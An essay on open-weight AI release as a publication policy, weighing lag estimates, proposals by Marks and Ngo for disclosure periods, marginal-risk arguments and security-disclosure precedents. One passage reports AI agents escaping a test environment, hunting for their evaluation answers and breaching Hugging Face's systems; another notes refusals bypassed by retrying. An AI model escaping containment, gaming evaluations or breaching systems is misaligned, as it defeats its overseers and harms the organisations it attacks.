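# Open-weight AI release as a publication policy, and the precedents from other fields

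## Releasing model weights, and what a publication policy contains

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download them. The weights are numbers that start out more or less random. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's output is good. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and together with a fairly short program that combines them with a user's input, they determine what the model can do.

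Ergo, a large model that Amazon published at the start of December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's report *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026). Training a model of that size takes a vast amount of computing, but copying it takes very little. At one or two bytes per weight, Ergo fits on an ordinary hard drive. Most of the argument about open weights concerns frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time, whether open or closed.

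### What the downloader gains and the developer loses

Someone who has the weights can run the model, study it, retrain it and republish it.

Users who run the model privately keep their prompts and answers on their own machines, and the developer cannot change or discontinue the model they are using. Small models run on a laptop or a phone. The largest need specialized hardware and people who know how to operate it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Studying the model means examining the weights directly. Some safety research requires this because researchers cannot tell from the model's answers alone how it produced them.

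Retraining, or fine-tuning, means continuing a model's training on one's own data. A user might do this to improve the model in a language its developer neglected, or to remove its safeguards, the measures that make it refuse or block harmful requests. Developers train some safeguards into the model and add others in the service around it. A user can then publish the modified version, called a derivative model, on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, which stores and distributes weights. If one person publishes a model with the safeguards removed, anyone who downloads it can use it without having to remove them again.

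Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, screen requests with a second program, ban users, fix newly discovered weaknesses, or switch the model off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviews these options in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and concludes that developers permanently lose them when they release the weights. The developer cannot monitor private copies. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If it deletes its own upload, the copies other people have made remain.

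The only safeguards that remain after release are those the developer trained into the weights, and they tend to be weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes them. A license can forbid certain uses, but its effect depends on the developer's ability to find and pursue violators. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the license prohibited it.

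Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional", meaning that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take back one it has published. Waiting keeps both options open, but it also has drawbacks, and a permanent release may do little harm. If equally capable models are already widely available, releasing another adds little risk. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the usual term for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

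### Open weights, open source and hosted access

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which overstates what most developers share. In software, open source means that people can read, change and redistribute a program's source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended it to AI, where it requires information about the training data as well as the weights and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe this definition requires. Fully open models do exist, though, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

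Whether a developer also releases the data and training code matters a good deal to science, because outsiders need them to rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it. It matters much less to misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model, retrain it and pass it on. So the term "open-weight" covers any model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the rest is public, and a rule about release has to govern the weights.

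With a hosted service, users send requests to a model over the internet and get answers back, but the weights stay with the company running the service. A developer can offer a model this way first and release its weights later. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own paid service on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4, as Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It released them on November 4. During those twelve days, anyone could use the model through the service, but Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights.

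### Who publishes the strongest models, and how far they trail

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin's (2026) opinion piece, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model and Ergo was the strongest American one. The best models overall are still closed, and several groups have tried to measure how far open models lag behind them. They usually take an open model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between the two.

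In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it has probably overstated the lag slightly. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at the network attack cost about $85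 with the closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, also for cybersecurity, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimate used an index of cyber skills on which GLM-5.3 was then the top open model. On December 3, Raschka (2026) put the lag at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before, while Ergo was 177 days behind.

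These figures conflict less than they seem to, because much of the spread comes from what each test measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the general index when its weights came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an update of December 8, found that it performed about as well on simulated network attacks as a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. Epoch AI found a similar pattern. In May 2026 it reported that open models lagged by an average of four months on its general index, well below its later cyber figure. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, reports a lag of about seven months at understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

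The estimates also depend on when they were made. Epoch made its October estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public, so it measured the lag for a different model than Raschka did. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind only because 29 days had passed.

The choice of benchmark is a further cause. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or not, and makers of open models have plausibly done more of this. If so, general indexes built largely from public tests overstate open models' abilities.

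All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even so, a lag of two to ten months is short. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities circulate without safeguards. Anyone who wanted a rule about a given level of capability would have roughly the same time to agree on one.

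### Norms, policies and the six clauses

A publication norm is an expectation that members of a field share about what they publish, when and in what form, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, scientists cite the work they build on mainly because colleagues would think badly of them if they didn't. A publication policy is a written rule, which people can read, apply to a case and accuse one another of breaking. A release policy is a publication policy for AI that sets when and how model weights may be released, and who decides. It is shared if several developers or platforms commit to the same one.

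In July 2025 no such common standard existed. Özcan and colleagues observed that one company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another freely published its equivalent after minimal testing. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still found no consensus on how to manage the risks of open weights.

Publication policies from different fields are hard to compare because one may be forty pages long and another a single paragraph. Breaking each into the same six clauses makes comparison easier. An ordinary scientific journal's policy contains all six.

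| Clause | What it settles | Example from a scientific journal |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which works the rule covers | Research articles go to outside reviewers; editorials do not. |
| Test | What has to be true before publication | The data support the conclusions. |
| Decision-maker | Who says yes or no | The editor decides, and the reviewers advise. |
| Conditions | What the author must do as part of publishing | Authors deposit their data in a public archive. |
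| Timing | When publication happens, and in what order | Reporters see the paper early but hold their stories until a set date. |
| Enforcement | What happens when someone breaks the rule | The journal retracts a paper whose authors invented their data. |

Each clause of a publication policy raises its own difficulty when applied to model weights. Scope comes first because there are so many models. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025, and Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. A single rule for all of them would be absurd. Tse and colleagues limit their rule to general-purpose models whose capabilities in risky areas "approach or match the current frontier", but someone still has to define that frontier.

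The policy's test might measure marginal risk. It might also include a worst-case evaluation, which assumes that the safeguards are gone and that a skilled user has trained the model further. The developer can decide alone, as is normal now, or the policy can require pre-publication review, in which someone assesses a finding for possible misuse before it is published. The policy could also make release conditional on publishing the test results or removing dangerous material from the training data.

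A policy can control the timing of publication by setting a disclosure period, which is a fixed time between warning those affected and publishing in full. It can also prescribe staged release, which widens access in steps and ends with full publication. The comparison with journals is weakest on enforcement. A journal that retracts a paper at least warns readers to stop relying on it. A notice withdrawing a model won't deter someone who wants the model for the same reason it was withdrawn, so a policy can penalize the publisher and perhaps the platform, but it can't recall the copies.

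Biologists, security researchers, physicists and cryptographers have worked under rules for findings they thought risky to publish. Could AI developers and hosting platforms govern the release of powerful models' weights in the same way, under one shared policy that specifies all six clauses?

A publication policy raises three questions, which can have different answers: whether anyone can write it, whether it would work, and whether developers and platforms would adopt it. A policy works if the people it names can carry it out and doing so reduces harm. The rule "Publish no model that would help a novice build a biological weapon" is easy to write, but it is useless if evaluators cannot tell which models those are. Even a rule that evaluators can apply may go unused if each developer expects its competitors to publish anyway.

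## The argument for a shared release policy, premise by premise

The AI safety researcher Sam Marks sketched a policy of this kind in *Thoughts on open source AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2023. Many people who worried about AI wanted to ban open releases of powerful models, but Marks thought a permanent ban naive because a model that is dangerous now may be harmless once the world has defenses against it. He proposed instead to handle a model's dangerous capabilities much as cryptographers handle a flaw in a widely used scheme. Someone who finds such a flaw warns the people affected, gives them a set time to fix it and then publishes.

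### Marks's protocol

Before a company may publish a model's weights, evaluators look for serious harms that the release would newly make possible. They need at least the tools that users will have, so they must be able to fine-tune the model, connect it to other software and use the best closed model for help. They might find that the model can write targeted phishing emails as well as a human expert can, and for many more victims, or that it can guide a layperson through making a new pathogen.

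The developer next discloses these findings and works with whoever can act on them until society could cope with everyone having the model. Against phishing, that might mean a free tool that reliably detects phishing emails as good as the model's. Against the pathogen, it might mean closing companies that synthesize DNA without screening their orders, or forcing them to screen. Marks thinks such measures are worth taking anyway, since a dangerous model could also get out illegally.

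The company may publish once someone has certified that the defenses are in place. If it publishes earlier, it counts as a bad actor and might be liable for the harm, though Marks was "not really sure" about the penalty. He also left question marks in the sketch where it would name who evaluates, who receives the findings and who certifies.

Marks tried the protocol on two cases. The first was Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released that summer. He thought evaluators would find no significant new harms, so there would be nothing to fix and Meta could publish. He acknowledged that participants in a hackathon had got useful instructions for obtaining and releasing the 1918 influenza virus from a fine-tuned Llama 2, but nobody knew how much worse they would have done with only the internet. The second case was a hypothetical model that has discovered how to turn rocks and air into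 a black hole. No defense is plausible, so nobody may ever publish the model.

Between those extremes, the effect depends on how AI develops. If models stay fairly harmless, developers test them and then publish them. If models soon become dangerous in ways nobody can defend against, the protocol is a ban "with extra steps", as Marks admitted. He saw this as an advantage, because each side gets the policy it wants if its own forecast turns out right.

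One reader objected under the post that the protocol would be a ban either way. The range of possible new harms is enormous, especially if evaluators must consider every fine-tuned version and added tool, so nobody could show that a model adds none. Most of the many open developers also could not afford the testing. Marks replied that he meant only foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, perhaps those trained with more than a set amount of computing. That would spare small developers and people who publish derivative models, but large developers would still have to show that their models add no new harms.

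The same reader pointed out that nobody has an incentive to do the certifying. In cryptography, the discoverer of a flaw publishes on a known date, which gives the owner of the flawed scheme a reason to hurry. Marks allowed no such deadline. If a defense takes ten years, the developer waits ten years, and the people who were supposed to build the defense lose nothing by being late. Marks saw this problem and suggested that governments fine companies that neglect the work. A fine might get a DNA company to act, but it is hard to see whom a government would fine for failing to protect the world from pandemics.

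Marks put his own endorsement at about 50%, mainly because he doubted that evaluators could foresee every harm. There would be few evaluators and millions of users with the same tools. An open model that is safe alongside today's best closed model might also become dangerous alongside next year's.

### A fixed period instead

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, adopted Marks's idea but restored the deadline, in a Twitter thread that LessWrong's *Open Source AI* index dates to July 31, 2024. Ngo generally favors open source, but he wanted open models to trail the best closed ones by a year or two so that the world could prepare. He believed they already did, so he saw no need for a rule yet. If they looked likely to catch up, he would require a disclosure period before the weights came out, so that people could build the model into their defenses, perhaps through a hosted service. He wanted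 the period to have a fixed length because red tape and special interests could otherwise delay a release indefinitely.

The lag is now between two and ten months, depending on the test, so the situation Ngo was content to leave alone has ended. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service twelve days before publishing its weights, which roughly followed the pattern he described. But no rule required the delay, and twelve days is very little time to build a defense.

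A fixed period also ends whether or not the defenses are ready. A reader of Marks's post anticipated this problem. A developer might promise that four years will be enough for some biodefense plan, then push for release anyway when the four years pass without one. Without exceptions, a fixed period would eventually lead to the release of the black-hole model too. The rule therefore needs an exception for harms that nobody can fix, and someone to decide when the exception applies.

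### The five premises

Marks and Ngo disagree about timing, but the case for a shared policy rests on the same premises in both versions:

1. Publishing the weights of some models would add serious harm to what existing models and tools already make possible.
2. Evaluators can recognize those models before release.
3. Delaying the release, or attaching conditions to it, reduces the harm.
4. Enough developers would comply.
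5. The platforms that distribute weights would back the rule.

If all five premises hold, a shared policy would reduce harm. Whether anyone should adopt it also depends on what people lose while they wait, and most of the case for openness concerns that loss. The first premise must be settled first, because the other four do not matter if no release adds serious harm. Those four are factual claims about testing, delay and behavior, and each can be checked against the records of other fields and of AI developers.

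### Whether any release adds serious harm

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued at length for the first premise in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far. But they expected that some near-future models would be too risky to open, "at least initially", because those models could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

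The main problem for Seger and colleagues' argument was the record of open-source software, where publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers because many people look for flaws and all users can benefit from each fix. They gave several reasons to expect less of this advantage with AI. Attackers can remove a model's safeguards, fine-tune it to add new skills, and learn of attacks they would not easily have found themselves. Defenders need a lot of time to study a model's flaws and often have no simple way to fix them.

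Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked what the harm should be compared with. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little if Wikipedia explains it too. They set out six steps for assessing this marginal risk. An analyst should

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how large the risk is without open models;
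3. describe the defenses that already exist;
4. show what open models add to the risk, given those defenses;
5. consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks. An incomplete study may still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues said, but it does not show that open models add risk.

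They reached different conclusions in their own two worked examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and even the operator of a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from an employee doing the same. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and anyone could then run the result on a laptop or phone, while closed developers could at least block such requests. So the first premise was already true in 2024 for one kind of harm, though a much less catastrophic one than Seger and colleagues feared.

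Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on hacking no longer holds up well. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defense. They also knew of no case in which an attacker had used an open model to automate the search for flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since become the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated network attacks, although neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so it evidently takes the first premise seriously. However, AISI tested only what the model can do in simulations, and nobody has yet measured how many real attacks it has added.

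For biological weapons, there is less evidence, and the potential harm is greater. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Models then improved, and when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing the weights of a model that could give such help would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year. Nearly all of them came from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he assumed killed about 30 million people. He put the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1%,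 the expected toll would be 30,000, so his total requires either a chance of around 0.3% or worse pandemics. The estimate is a guess, which he presented as very uncertain, but even a tenth of that toll would be serious harm.

It is sound to ask how much risk a release adds to what already exists, but this marginal risk is a poor release test if the baseline keeps moving. OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this comparison a "moving target". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each raise the number of successful attacks by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6, though each could pass as a small addition. A policy could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a certain date.

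The comparison also covers the model only as it is on the day of release. Tse and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous than the version the developer tested. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues called for such comparisons.

Few people now deny the first premise outright. In July 2026 a large group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes restrictions but concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". People disagree about how capable a model must be before its release does serious harm, and about how much good that release does.

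### What openness is worth

More than 270 organizations had signed that letter by August 3, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices, a cost that anyone who downloaded them avoided. Open models also keep customers from depending on one supplier. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that benefits from cheap models, so they have a financial interest in open release, as Anthropic has in selling closed models. The argument about competition is still sound, within limits. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration in the chip market.

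A further argument about power is that if people come to depend on AI for most of what they do, a few companies could decide what everyone's AI will and won't help with. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), compares users who own their models to free yeomen and users of corporate services to serfs. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that the developers of closed models alone decide what counts as acceptable behavior, while anyone can adapt an open model. According to the July letter, a handful of closed models would also be single points of failure, which can suffer breaches or go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

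Research is the other large benefit. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (November 2023) defends open release on behalf of researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, provided that open models trail the leading laboratories by a significant margin. Greenblatt thinks that releasing a model would probably be worth it even with the death toll he estimated, because outside safety research and greater public awareness would reduce the roughly 30% chance he gives of AI systems taking control from humans. However, he would not campaign for such a release, and said that a company making one on its own authority would be acting in a "unilateral and aggressive" way.

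A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that the research benefit is so large, because safety researchers had barely used the biggest open models of the time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and mostly worked with versions small enough to run cheaply. If that is still true, developers could hold back the largest models for a while and keep publishing small ones, with little loss to research. Greenblatt also accepted that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Seger and colleagues proposed such access, along with staged release and more public oversight of developers' decisions. These substitutes would serve researchers fairly well, but they would do much less for a company or government that wants a model no supplier can take away.

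The case for openness is strong against a ban but weaker against a months-long delay, because users still get nearly all the benefits later. The exception would be a benefit that people need immediately, and defense against attacks may be one.

### Defense, and the breach at Hugging Face

Defenders of openness have long argued that wider access to a technology lets more people protect against its misuse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) based this argument on the history of computer security. Three years later, an attack on the largest hosting platform tested it in practice.

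In July 2026, an attack carried out entirely by AI agents breached part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several clusters of computers over a weekend. To analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through the developers' paid services. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands and looked like an attacker's. The staff then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside the company.

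That account comes from Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relays the same sequence of events. OpenAI later announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the breach. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they had escaped from a test environment and were searching for the answers to their evaluation.

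So the report that an American company fell back on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, is accurate, and it is good evidence that a defender can need a model that nobody else controls. The model was also strong. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated its hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. The breach also supports Nvidia's point in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that the risks of misuse are not unique to open systems, since the attackers were closed models in their developer's own tests.

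The case is weaker evidence against a release policy. Hugging Face stated that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The obstacle was a filter that could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Closed developers could remove that obstacle by giving vetted responders special access, although the stolen credentials would still have to leave Hugging Face's own systems. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only a month earlier, on June 16. A 90-day disclosure period starting that day would have kept the weights from Hugging Face in July, leaving it with an older open model. Ngo's early access through a hosted service would have helped only if that service did not block the same requests. A policy that delays weights should therefore give defenders the weights first, or at least a version that will work on real attacks.

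One incident cannot settle whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer probably differs by field. A company can repair its software in days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026 that defenders may be much worse off in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defenses take years to make and distribute. Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine which are dangerous.

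Alexander would rather wait, because he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore expects a small disaster to come first and governments to act in response. He notes that the median death toll among the bioterrorist incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero. His own best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while it would still be small. Also, a government that reacts to the first disaster can block future releases but can't stop the use of models already published.

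### Why the policy would have to be shared

Even if every developer were careful and wanted only the common good, they could still publish too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. If any one person can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced rabbits before him and had not. He thought a few could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

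The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the probability that one developer wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial, and let n be the number of developers who could make it. Each judges correctly with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one gets it wrong and publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the danger and releasing the weights, the probability that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The probability that at least one releases the weights is therefore about 65%. Reducing that to 10% would require cutting each developer's chance of error to about 1%.

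The formula assumes that the errors are independent. But developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, the same as for one developer. If they overlapped only partly, it would be between 10% and 65%. The model also leaves out self-interest, though competition gives developers selfish reasons to publish.

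Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests, a rule they call the principle of conformity. In one of their examples, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. If four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. This works only if everyone knows roughly how many others could act and expects them to hold back too. A published policy can provide both the number and a reason to expect restraint from the others.

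Without a shared release policy, a single developer's caution may achieve little. Transformer pointed out that within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have tested their models and judged them safe, but outsiders could not check. Seger and colleagues wanted developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to write release standards together, with governments enforcing them where the stakes were high enough. Amodei thinks that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. That follows, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

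Signing the same document is not enough, however. If ten developers adopt one test and each applies it in private with a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is still up to 65%. The policy must require them to share evidence or accept a common evaluator's decision. A common evaluator brings the figure back to 10%, but when it is wrong, everyone who relies on it is wrong too.

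Requiring many approvals creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a form of the same curse. If a harmless model needs the consent of ten reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting by mistake, someone will block it about 65% of the time. Marks's protocol is vulnerable to this problem because any party that has to certify the defenses can hold up a release forever. Under Ngo's fixed period, a mistaken objection delays the release by some months.

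## Disclosure periods in computer security

The practice that Marks borrowed is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and most security researchers now follow it. It is a compromise between publishing a flaw at once, which would alert attackers along with everyone else, and keeping quiet, in which case the flaw might never be fixed and an attacker might find it anyway. The finder first warns only the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. Before the disclosure deadline, the vendor is supposed to write a correction, called a patch, for users to install.

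### How the deadlines came about

In the 1990s, supporters of "full disclosure" posted security flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq as soon as they found them. They thought users had a right to know and that vendors would do nothing without pressure. Vendors wanted secrecy until they had a patch, however long that took. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded body that has handled reports of flaws since 1988, compromised. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions, for instance when attackers were already using a flaw or when the fix required changing a technical standard. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits, the programs that show how to attack through a flaw.

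For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When Google set up the team in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before the patch was due, and less than two weeks later it published flaws in Apple's products. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* describes the dispute that followed. Google kept the deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors whose patch was nearly ready.

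Later changes concerned the time after a patch comes out. Attackers study patches to find the flaw, then attack people who have not updated. In 2020 Project Zero began publishing on day 90 even if the patch had come out earlier, hoping that vendors who wanted more time for users to update would patch sooner. Willis (2021) reported that they mostly did not, and announced the next version, "90+30". It gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and, if they met the deadline, gave users 30 more days to install it. Vendors had 7 days to patch flaws already used in attacks. Willis expected to shorten the periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team kept 90+30 until November 2026.

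### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

According to Project Zero's records, vendors nearly always meet its deadline. The rate was lower in the project's first months. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of the first 154 repaired flaws within 90 days. By July 2025, Project Zero had handled 2,131 flaws under the deadline and published 95 of them without a patch. It had granted extensions in only ten cases, so vendors had good reason to believe its threats to publish.

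Repairs also got faster. Schoen (2022) found that the average repair time for 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021 fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Vendors missed one deadline in 2021, compared with about nine a year previously.

Some of the improvement may come from changes in what the team examined. Schoen's table lists Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux separately. If their shares of the reports had stayed as they were in 2019, their combined average would have fallen only from about 68 days to 62. Most of the remaining drop comes from dozens of other vendors, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen acknowledges that the team may have picked different targets among these vendors.

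A larger weakness is that every flaw in these figures had a deadline, so there are no flaws without deadlines to compare them with. Vendors may also hurry to fix the flaws Project Zero reports while leaving others waiting, which the team says some have done. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) offers a better comparison, between flaws that had become public and flaws that were still secret, using combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It estimates that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. This is good evidence that publicity makes vendors hurry, although the flaws that became public may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture.

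There is also an economic reason to expect the effect. Attacks hurt a vendor's customers more than the vendor, so the vendor tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a mathematical model by the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, a public body chooses the length of the secret period and the vendor chooses when to patch. The public body does best by making the period shorter than the vendor would like. But a rushed patch may be a bad one. Willis (2020) worried that vendors were "papering over the cracks", so that attackers needed only small changes to get their exploits working again.

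### The SHA-1 collision

Most of these cases involve one flaw and one vendor. The 2017 break of SHA-1 is more like the release of a model, because thousands of organizations used SHA-1 and none could repair it for the others.

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code. Programs compare these codes to check whether two files are the same or whether someone has altered one. This works only if nobody can make a collision, a pair of different files with the same code. Someone who could make a collision might get a person to approve one insurance contract and then substitute another with very different terms.

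Cryptographers had known of weaknesses in SHA-1 since 2004, and the US standards agency NIST deprecated it in 2011, according to *SHA-1 Collisions*, seminar notes by Team Cinnamon. Many systems kept using it. On February 23, 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files that looked different but had the same SHA-1 hash. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reported that this had taken about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations. Trying files at random would have taken over 100,000 times as much work.

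The researchers wanted everyone to move to newer hash functions, and CWI's announcement carried the headline *'Industry deprecation proved to be too slow'*. They said they would wait 90 days before releasing the program that would let anyone make such pairs of PDFs. In the meantime they offered a free detector, and Google added protection to Gmail.

Withholding the program delayed others by about two days. SHA-1 reads a file in blocks and updates a running value after each one. Once two files have reached the same value, anyone can add identical data to both and their codes will match. The researchers had also designed the start of their PDFs so that a small difference there determined which of two pictures appeared on the screen. In Pursuit of Laziness (2017), a programming blog, pointed out that people could therefore make more matching pairs by copying the opening of the published PDFs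 and attaching their own pictures, without repeating the computation. By February 25, the programmer nneonneo had put a tool for this, *sha1collider* (2017), on GitHub. Marks used the case as his example in *Thoughts on open source AI*, and thought that Google had not given enough detail for others to reproduce the result immediately.

The published files also caused damage without any tool. PCWorld's *SHA 1 collision can break SVN code repositories* (2017) reported that within hours, someone added both files to the code repository of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, which corrupted it. The repository ran on Subversion, a program that used SHA-1 to recognize duplicate files. The person who added them was a WebKit developer writing a security test, according to Slashdot's *Apache Subversion Fails SHA-1 Collision Test, Exploit Moves Into The Wild*.

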